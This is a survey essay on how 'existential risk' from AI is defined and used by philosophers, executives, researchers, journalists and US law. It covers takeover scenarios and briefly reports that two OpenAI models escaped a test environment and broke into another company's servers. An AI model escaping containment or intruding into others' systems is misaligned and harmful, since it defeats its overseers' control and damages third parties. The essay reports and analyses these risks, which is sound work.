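The sign ∪ means "or", and more than one endpoint can occur. Under this definition, an endpoint is an outcome, so a low chance of recovery doesn't by itself make a collapse irreversible. This differs from the expected-value definitions, under which a low enough chance of recovery is sufficient.

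### Five cases

Examples make the differences easier to see. The table shows the most natural reading of each definition.

| Case | Bostrom | Ord | Cotton-Barratt and Ord; Greaves | Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills all humans and builds a thriving civilisation | No, read literally | No, if the AIs are moral agents | No, if the new civilisation is valuable enough | Yes |
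| Humans live on comfortably but permanently without power | Probably | Probably | Only if most expected value is lost | No |
| A worldwide tyranny becomes permanent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 99% of people die and civilisation recovers | No | No | No, if recovery was likely all along | No |
| Many smaller AI harms add up to collapse | Yes, if permanent | Yes, if permanent | Yes, if the harms count as one event and recovery is unlikely | No, unless everyone dies |

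The thriving AI civilisation is a difficult case for Bostrom's definition. The AI is intelligent and comes from Earth, so read literally, the definition does not count humanity's replacement as extinction. The AI's potential may also be greater than ours. Torres made this point with a story in which someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer. Copies of the mind make themselves superintelligent, destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Torres called this the problem of bad extinction.

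Bostrom clearly didn't intend that result. He listed a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator among his "bangs", a category meant for disasters that end Earth-originating intelligent life. But if a superintelligence is itself intelligent life from Earth, the example doesn't fit the category. The word "desirable" in the 2013 version resolves the calculator case, but it doesn't obviously resolve the case of an AI civilisation full of art and friendship.

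Other philosophers partly accept the conclusion. Greaves thinks that, from an impartial point of view, a new dominant species need not be a catastrophe if it is intelligent and sentient. She thinks this could also be true of an AI that feels nothing, provided it creates large numbers of other beings with good lives. Killing eight billion people would still be an atrocity, but the question here is whether it would also destroy the value of the future. On her approach, the answer can depend on how we describe the event. "An AI kills everyone" may eliminate most of the expected value, because most such AIs might build nothing worthwhile, while "an AI kills everyone and builds a thriving civilisation" may not.

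Torres suggested defining the victims as the present population or any future population "that we care about". This definition gives the right answer in both of Torres's stories only because the speaker can choose whom to care about. Sienicki and Sienicki class biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They acknowledge that anyone who allows for successors would have to revise the scheme.

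The case of comfortable but powerless humans is perhaps the most important for AI, since people could reach that position without a war or any obvious disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as existential even if everyone is healthy and prosperous. Ord's definition probably includes it too, because humanity would be stuck far below what it could have achieved. It might not count under Bostrom's, because the machines in charge could fulfil the potential of Earth-originating life without us. On the expected-value definitions, it counts only if one expected the future to hold much more than pleasant life on Earth, such as a trillion years of life among the stars.

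The wide and narrow definitions differ most clearly over permanent tyranny. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a tyranny that oppresses humanity for thousands of years, until a volcano causes extinction. Under the narrow definition, which counts only extinction, the volcano is the existential catastrophe, whereas the wide definitions count the tyranny itself as one.

If 99% of people died today, about 80 million would be left. This would be a global catastrophe on any account, but it isn't existential under any of the definitions if civilisation recovers and there was never much reason to doubt that it would. If recovery looked very unlikely at the time, the expected-value definitions imply that there was an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. Greaves describes an unlikely escape from tyranny in this way. It isn't obvious how that fits with her requirement that the loss be permanent.

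### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the case of many smaller harms "accumulative" risk and contrasts it with "decisive" risk. Chin also mentions this division in a review of ways to classify AI risks. Decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a superintelligence escapes control and abruptly takes over. In the accumulative kind, AI causes many lesser harms that make each other worse, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, economic disruption and a general loss of trust. These harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived sets off an irreversible collapse.

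The distinction is about the route to a catastrophe and not about which outcomes count as one. None of the definitions mentions speed, and Bostrom's whimpers were slow by design. The expected-value definitions do have some difficulty, because they refer to "an event". Suppose that 50 successive harms each remove 5% of whatever expected value is left. No single harm comes close to qualifying, but together they remove about 92% of it:

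1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92

One can treat the whole series as a single event. Greaves also considers a definition that compares expected value at two dates, which would count a slow decline without having to identify the moment of disaster. She mildly prefers her other definition, for reasons unrelated to how fast the decline happens.

If both kinds count, the line between existential risk and the present harms of AI is much less sharp. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the common complaint that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from misinformation, loss of privacy and biased algorithms. If such harms can accumulate into a collapse, work on misinformation may also reduce existential risk, and people who focus on present harms have less to disagree about with those who focus on future catastrophe than both groups think.

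Almost any harm could count as an existential risk if it only has to contribute to a collapse someday, so applying the label would require an argument about how the harms combine and why society couldn't recover. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a similar argument for every route to catastrophe, and point out that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence that it would be permanent. Ord dates a delayed catastrophe to the point of no return, but in a slow decline people might pass that point without noticing.

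The wider category also affects any attempt to put a number on the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome E according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe C happens:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The second term covers futures in which, for example, people hand over one decision after another to machines until they can no longer take them back. Someone who considers only disasters will leave this term out. The split differs slightly from Kasirzadeh's, because here a slow build-up that ends in a sudden collapse belongs in the first term.

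### Whose values?

Critics of the wide definitions object that nobody can apply them without taking a view about what humanity ought to become. Torres argued in 2015 that there are no "facts of the matter" to settle what "potential" means. A transhumanist may think of posthumans and economic growth, while an anarcho-primitivist may think of a return to hunting and gathering, and others would measure progress by happiness, as Bhutan does. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make the more political objection that a definition based on lost value ties a field that claims to speak for humanity to one group's values, which most people don't share. They want researchers to study the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society.

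The objection is right about the definitions, but a term can depend on values and still be technical. The engineers' definition of risk refers to harm, and nobody can identify a harm without some idea of what is good for people. Doctors also need such an idea to call a condition a disease. But people agree far more about healthy bodies than about the ideal future, so the objection is strongest where ideals for the future conflict. A transhumanist would consider a permanent return to the Stone Age an existential catastrophe and a primitivist would welcome it, but neither would welcome a permanent tyranny with mass surveillance.

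Restricting the term to extinction removes this dispute from the definition, but people can still disagree about whether extinction would be bad. Greaves notes that some philosophers think human extinction would be good, because of what people do to other animals, and that some ethical theories don't clearly imply it would be bad. In response to the demand for a neutral definition, she proposes keeping the evaluative term and letting scientists use ordinary factual language to study particular events that might fall under it, such as an irreversible AI-enabled takeover. In practice, this is close to what Cremer and Kemp recommend.

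### Loose usage and several senses

Swoboda and colleagues also complain that people on both sides of the AI debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. On their reading, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio treats "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Aidan Gomez, a company founder who thinks the worry is overblown, switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Swoboda and colleagues also criticise *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for using "catastrophic" and "existential" without explaining the difference.

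One of their examples seems to be wrong. They write that Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* offers no definition and that its scenarios ultimately lead to extinction. Carlsmith does loosely define existential catastrophe, as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take, which is close to the expected-value definitions. His argument also ends with a separate premise that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, and that premise would make little sense if he meant only extinction.

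Chin is a clearer exception. He defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. For existential risk he uses Ord's definition, and adds that existential risk is a subset of catastrophic risk. Because he states both definitions, a reader can see that this isn't quite right. A world that peacefully gave up technological progress forever would meet Ord's definition without mass deaths or much disruption.

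Swoboda and colleagues give a handful of examples rather than a systematic count, so they don't show how common the confusion is. It still matters when it occurs, because an accident that kills five million people is very different from one that kills everybody, and readers can't tell which is meant if a writer uses "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

Defenders of the term can reply that many technical terms have several precise senses. Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of "species", some based on interbreeding and others on ancestry or appearance. Polar bears and brown bears can have fertile young together, yet most zoologists count them as two species. Such disagreements don't make "species" a slogan. This is a good reply, but only for people who make clear which sense they mean. Greaves cares less about which definition people choose than about whether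 they are clear about it.

By that standard, "existential risk" is adequately defined. It has a few published definitions, and the people who use them know how they differ and can say which cases the differences affect. But people often use the term without defining it in articles and speeches about AI, where it may mean extinction, a permanent loss of control over the future, or just something very bad.

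## "Risk of extinction from AI" in the speech of executives and researchers

Several famous people began warning the general public about AI in 2014, mostly without using philosophers' terms such as "existential risk". On 1 May, The Independent published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which began by discussing the film *Transcendence*. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The article uses the words "existential risk" only when it names the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as one of the few institutes doing serious research on the subject.

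Elon Musk came closer to the term in October 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He had recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter that August and may have taken the idea from Bostrom, but he said "threat" instead of "risk" and didn't define the phrase. Reporters were at least as interested in a line in the same talk comparing AI research to summoning a demon.

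In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up investment firm, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. Both were talking about the end of humanity before they had an AI product to sell, though Musk had already invested in DeepMind.

The next burst of publicity came in March 2023 with the "pause letter" from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and Tallinn helped set up. Its signatories, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" (quoted in Serazio) and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. They also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. The body of the letter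 mentions neither extinction nor existential risk, though the latter term appears in the titles of some works in its notes. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed the letter kept to the pause. Musk started a new AI company, xAI, the same year.

### The sentence of May 2023

The word "extinction" reached a much larger public two months later. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He had gone to Montreal as a student worried that superintelligence could cause human extinction. He hoped the experts had good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody was thinking about it. He said the subject was "taboo" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers.

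The Center for AI Safety published the statement on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "open up discussion". It also wanted to create common knowledge among experts of how many of them took these risks seriously, which makes sense if Krueger is right about the taboo. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private.

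The Center didn't explain, with the statement or in its press release, why the sentence refers to extinction and not to existential risk. The most likely reason is that everybody knows what extinction is. According to a news article from the time, copied on techyes.pages.dev, the organisers kept the statement short so that as many people as possible could accept it. To agree on "existential risk", the signatories would have needed to agree on what humanity's potential consists of, and a group that included a climate scientist, a congressman and several Chinese engineers would probably not have done so. The narrower word meant that someone who mainly feared a permanent AI-run dictatorship had to sign a sentence about a different risk.

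Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed the statement but wrote on his blog within days that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered serious but not a cause for panic. Nobody knows how many other signatories read the sentence the same way, so the list is not a reliable count of people who expect, or even fear, human extinction.

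More than 350 people had signed by the first day. The Center sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", categories that don't separate academics from executives. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are listed as AI scientists, while Altman is in the other group with the cryptographer Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor. Going by the listed jobs of the first 50 names, 22 worked only at universities or public research institutes and 20 at technology companies. One, David Silver, had a post at both DeepMind and University College London, and the remaining seven included politicians, officials and Hendrycks.

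Academics were at least as well represented as industry, although the first 50 signatories are the most prominent names rather than a random sample, and a professor may also own shares in a start-up. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the writers of the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning among the signatories, and notes that no leaders from Meta signed.

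The statement's official title has always been the milder "Statement on AI Risk", which the Center still used in January 2026. The press release had "extinction" in its title from the first day, so both names date from 2023. Someone who forwarded the statement to an Australian mailing list used a stronger subject line, *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*.

Ursula von der Leyen quoted the sentence to the European Parliament in her annual address on 13 September 2023, crediting it to AI developers, academics and experts. Kayser-Bril describes it as a letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out the professor who initiated it and the non-profit that published it. He is more accurate in noting that von der Leyen went on within seconds to praise the "voluntary rules" that American companies had designed.

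Some scientists wanted the subject dropped. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of "actual risks". Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price helped to found the Cambridge centre, so he is hardly neutral, but the principle is ordinary risk management. Whether a speculative risk can be ignored therefore depends on how speculative it is and how bad the outcome would be.

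### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself.

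Journalists introduced the word "existential" into coverage of Coxon's warning; he didn't use it in the posts that newspapers quoted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had resigned over a technology that "poses existential risks to humanity", and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described his warning as one about an "existential threat". Newspapers had also added the word when they covered the 2023 statement. Some readers who complain about AI insiders' jargon are probably objecting to words that reporters chose.

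Other researchers supported Coxon within hours, and Zeteo reproduced several of their posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making such a system reliably pursue what people intend. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more careful, writing that he didn't know his probability for "literal extinction" but thought AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways.

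Wolfe's word "literal" shows someone inside a company separating extinction from a broader class of bad outcomes without philosophical terms. Samuel Marks of Anthropic made the same separation when he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The headline mentions extinction, but irreversible loss of control could leave everyone alive. Such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe on most of the wide definitions but not on the narrow one.

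Reports soon mixed up who had estimated what. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press story, credited Coxon with estimating a 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade. In the original posts, Hubinger put the chance at *more* than 10% and Coxon gave no percentage. "By the end of the decade" is also about four years away, not ten. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the BBC on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction. Later that month Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neither is reported to have given a time limit.

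The speakers agree less than these figures suggest, because a 10% chance over ten years is a more alarming claim than a 10% chance at some point. It is also unclear how independently they reached the figures, since 10% is the sort of round number people choose when they think something is unlikely but still too likely to accept.

The size of the audience for Coxon's warning isn't evidence that it is right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with those from earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although Leike was much more senior. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference, because most Americans had turned against new data centres that year.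 He also mentions "availability cascades", in which a claim, whether true or false, comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up, and for independent auditors to check them. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with him on social media the same day (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest labs set aside years of feuding to endorse a slower pace within nine hours. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

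Amodei's essay used milder language than his employees' posts. In the passages quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), he wrote that "these risks are serious" and that building the technology too fast would be "reckless". Four days earlier, Anthropic's head of alignment science had written that the technology could kill all humans.

### Choice of words

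The table gives one typical remark for each of several prominent speakers, from 2025 or 2026 where possible.

| Speaker | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | February 2025 | "only a 20% chance of annihilation" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | His p(doom) is "non-zero" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
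| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | Developers may need to slow down so that society can catch up |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | January 2026 | Respected people have done damage with a "doomer narrative" |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | June 2023 | The idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a "category error" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | A 10% chance of human extinction is a reasonable estimate |
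| Yoshua Bengio | October 2025 | Even a 1% chance of an event like extinction is unacceptable |
| Yann LeCun | October 2024 | The idea of AI as an existential threat is "complete B.S." |
| Andrew Ng | June 2023 | He can't see how AI poses a meaningful risk of extinction |
| Emily Bender, with Alex Hanna | May 2025 | Talk of AI doom is another form of AI hype |

Of the four executives who run leading labs, only Musk names the worst outcome plainly. Hassabis used the informal term p(doom), which his interviewer had introduced, but declined to give a number. Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is too vague for anyone to say afterwards whether it had happened, since it could mean extinction, a dictatorship or a very long recession.

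Amodei seems to have thought about his vocabulary more than the others. In January 2026 he published an essay on AI risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which criticised "doomerism". He thought it had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and disliked its exaggerated language, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported. He had himself signed a sentence about extinction during that period. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote of "AI autonomy risks", a bureaucratic phrase unlikely to alarm many people.

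Altman's public language has also become milder. In 2015 he wrote about the continued existence of humanity. In July 2026, shortly after two of his company's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers, he talked about giving society a chance to catch up. He may be less worried than he was, or he may be speaking more mildly because he now has a company to protect.

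The executives who reject the language have commercial interests too. Huang sells the chips that every lab needs, and Andreessen invests in AI companies. Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill people a "category error". He argues that AI isn't a living thing shaped by evolution to struggle for survival, so it has no motive to kill anyone. That objection applies only to a machine that *wants* to get rid of people. Wiener's worry in 1960 was about a machine that efficiently pursues a purpose someone gave it by mistake, which requires no desire to survive. In October 2023 Andreessen went further and listed "existential risk" beside "sustainability" and "social responsibility" as names for a campaign to demoralise society.

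Among the researchers, Hinton and Bengio generally say "extinction" when they mean it, though Bengio treats it as one of several catastrophic events, along with the destruction of democracies. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, didn't sign the 2023 statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted. He understands the term but disputes the danger, arguing that current systems aren't nearly clever enough and that engineers will design safe ones.

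In *Existential Risk?*, his response to the statement, Ng said he greatly respected some of its signatories. Elsewhere he described pandemics, climate change and asteroids as existential risks to "large parts of humanity", and thought AI would help with all of them. Neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's covers a risk to only part of humanity. Ng is among the best-known teachers of machine learning in the world, so his remark is a small sign that specialists can use the term confidently without knowing its definition.

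Bender has the most thorough objection. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who promise abundance share an inflated picture of what the machines can do. Bender dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers descriptions such as "synthetic text extruding machines". She thinks the phrase "existential risk from AI" is already mistaken in calling these systems AI, whatever it claims about extinction. Her preferred description suited the chatbots of 2023 better than it suits current systems, which break into companies' computers during tests, but her criticism of loose language about machines doesn't depend on how capable they are.

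### Is the warning a sales pitch?

The simplest version of the marketing argument is that warnings about AI's danger make it sound powerful. Serazio, a professor of communication, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both want to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Investors need a reason to pay that much, and he jokes that an AI able to end civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". He counts Coxon's warning as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

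Kayser-Bril compares AI executives to the heads of several American cigarette companies, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to fight regulation by demanding more evidence of harm. He thinks AI executives fight regulation more effectively by talking about harm so large and remote that discrimination and deepfakes look trivial beside it, and by presenting themselves as the only people able to prevent it. He doesn't claim there was a secret meeting, and says they probably just saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

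Andreessen and Ng share the suspicion, but they believe companies talk about extinction to get regulation rather than avoid it. In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open-source models. Heavy regulation would suit them, since small competitors couldn't afford to comply. Andreessen borrowed an old economists' story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaign against alcohol and bootleggers profit from the ban. The two accusations are compatible if companies want strict licences for future systems and weak rules on present ones, but neither strict nor weak regulation would by itself show that companies had planned it.

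The term's age counts against any claim that the companies invented it, though Kayser-Bril doesn't quite say they did. He says that until recently policymakers took "AI risks" to mean proven ones, and that documents such as those of the US government in 2016 never listed societal collapse among them. The best-known American document of that year, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, did describe a scenario that left humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The report mentioned that industry leaders had recently stirred up such fears, and advised that these fears should have little influence on current policy. Officials had therefore heard of the idea, but Kayser-Bril is right that they gave it little weight.

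Academic use is a stronger objection to the marketing argument. Krueger and many of the professors who signed in 2023 had no AI company to promote, and by his account there were years when the subject could damage a researcher's career but not yet help it. Hinton left Google in May 2023 partly so that he could speak freely. Professors do compete for grants and attention, and some of the money for AI safety research comes from people with stakes in AI companies, so the professors were not entirely disinterested. But career incentives don't easily explain why people held the view when it was unpopular. Executives may still have found the professors' warning convenient later.

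Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately, whereas a marketing campaign should be louder in public than in private. Marks added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Amodei's careful public wording fits Coxon's description. Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he was two months short of the vesting date.

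This evidence has limits. Nobody outside the companies can check what executives say in private. Anthropic also hasn't hidden the language everywhere. The Jerusalem Post reports that it planned to warn investors in its share offering of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". And a sincere employee may still be good publicity. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival and that the fear was not "galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo's editors asked whether he and his colleagues would do it once the shares are worth billions. That is a fair question about their courage, but the answer would be weak evidence of whether they mean what they write.

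Events since Kayser-Bril wrote in April 2026 also cast doubt on the idea that such talk keeps regulators away. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a British MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models, while Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The critic Newport took Hubinger's post at face value in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If a company tells people that its product might kill them, some will want the product stopped. Kayser-Bril remarks that the nuclear industry always played down its dangers, and he takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. It could equally be a sign that the strategy is a bad one, and that the people who talk this way mostly believe what they say.

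The companies' behaviour still leaves room for cynicism. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the same month that their chief executives called for a slower pace, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the labs' idea of pacing themselves was "don't speed up a lot". Most plausibly, many people in the industry sincerely fear extinction, the fear also helps to sell the product, and executives emphasise it more or less depending on the audience.

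### Does it distract from present harms?

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people is partly testable. Swoboda and colleagues broke it into steps and found most of them poorly supported. One step is that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment to AI, but they suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Another is that executives use the distant risk to keep present harms out of view. Against this, Swoboda and colleagues point to the agreements with which OpenAI discouraged departing staff from criticising it, which would have suppressed talk of every kind of harm, including extinction. They accept that executives who oppose regulation while offering to regulate themselves could draw attention away from current problems.

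Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect ordinary people. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

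People who read the doom headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The next table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The P values in brackets are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

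| Rating of present harms | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven changes is negative, but it is also the largest in the table and just misses significance. It comes from the second study, in which people who had read about the end of humanity thought present harms would matter somewhat less if they happened, roughly as the critics predict. The effect disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one at random. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias,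 misinformation or job losses.

Participants in every group of the third study thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is strange if one of the harms is human extinction, so many participants may have taken the doomsday statements as a general expression of alarm. If so, the public understands "existential" much as people in the industry use "really, really badly".

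The experiments measured opinions right after a few minutes' reading, so they can't show the effect of years of coverage. They also didn't survey the people who award research grants or draft laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. A member of parliament, for example, can care equally about two problems and still have time for a hearing on only one. Testing that version of the complaint would mean comparing how much time and money parliaments, newspapers and funders gave to each kind of risk before and after May 2023.

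## The terms that laws, official reports and company policies use

People who draft laws usually have to define the terms they use. Most laws about AI use terms other than "existential risk". The main exception is an American law on disaster planning, which defines "existential risk" but covers AI only under the heading of "emerging technologies".

### "Existential risk" in American law

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill, which became law on 23 December 2022. This was about three weeks after ChatGPT's public release and five months before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction, so the statement can't explain the Act's wording.

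Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human ...". It separately defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress thus chose the narrow sense of "existential risk", so a permanent tyranny could be at most a global catastrophic risk. Unlike the engineers' definition of risk, the definition of existential risk leaves out probability, so any possible route to extinction counts, however unlikely.

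The Act also defines a much looser joint term, "global catastrophic and existential threats". It covers threats that may bring about "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization", and doesn't mention extinction. The Act takes its definition of "critical infrastructure" from an older law about systems vital to the United States, so a long nationwide power failure could arguably qualify. The examples include pandemics, nuclear war and supervolcanoes, and end with "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies".

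Under the Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with other federal officials, including those from NASA, the Treasury and the FBI. They had a year to report to Congress and must report again every ten years. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act also requires a strategy for keeping civilians safe and healthy in a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it. The basic needs listed in the Act include food, water and shelter. Such planning would help after a pandemic but not after extinction, so the Act's practical provisions are mostly about global catastrophic risk. The Act gives these duties to officials, not to companies that build AI.

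### RAND's assessment

Willis and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that runs an analysis centre for the Department of Homeland Security, wrote the assessment that the Act called for. They thanked, among others, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who wrote the 2007 article on human extinction in *Risk Analysis*. The report is less alarmed about AI than one would expect if, as a sceptic might suspect, a small group of like-minded people had got hold of a government contract.

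The report starts from the Act's definition but describes disagreements about what counts as extinction. Some researchers would call humanity extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left, others only once everyone had died. People also disagree about whether humanity would survive if everyone uploaded their minds to computers. To allow for such difficulties, Willis and colleagues interpreted both of the Act's terms to include consequences other than deaths, such as damage to well-being and institutions. That is an odd reading of the statutory definition of "existential risk", whose main advantage is that it counts only one outcome.

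The Act gives no numbers for global catastrophic risk, so Willis and colleagues considered a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage, taken from a paper submitted to the UN's disaster-reduction office. Cancer already kills about 10 million people a year, and heart and circulatory disease more than 20 million, so they concluded that the threshold must be meant for new and sudden events. They also concluded that it would miss slow damage and the collapse of governments, and they used it alongside other measures. They counted slow disasters as global catastrophic risks too, such as AI gradually spreading through critical infrastructure until civilisation collapses.

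The Act's phrase "emerging technologies" could cover many technologies. RAND's researchers assessed two, AI and synthetic biology, and gave AI its own chapter. They thought AI differed from hazards such as asteroids because it has no physical force of its own. It mostly makes other dangers worse, either because malicious people use it or because it runs important systems in ways nobody intended. In nuclear war, for example, they were less worried about a machine that launches missiles than about one that gives a human commander a false warning that an attack is under way.

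The report's summary table lists human extinction as a possible outcome of asteroids and nuclear war. The worst outcome it lists for AI is "human disempowerment", which would be an existential catastrophe under most of the philosophers' wide definitions but not under the Act.

In 2024, Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could happen within 30 years, and thought the chance over a century was unknowable. They described the scenarios as thought exercises among philosophers of AI, and judged that there was little evidence of any kind about how likely or how bad an AI catastrophe would be. Two of OpenAI's models have since escaped from a test environment. Such incidents make loss of control a less purely philosophical subject, though they don't show that a takeover is likely. The next report isn't due until 2033, but the political scientist Pielke, in *Global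 Existential Risks*, suggests an update every year or two.

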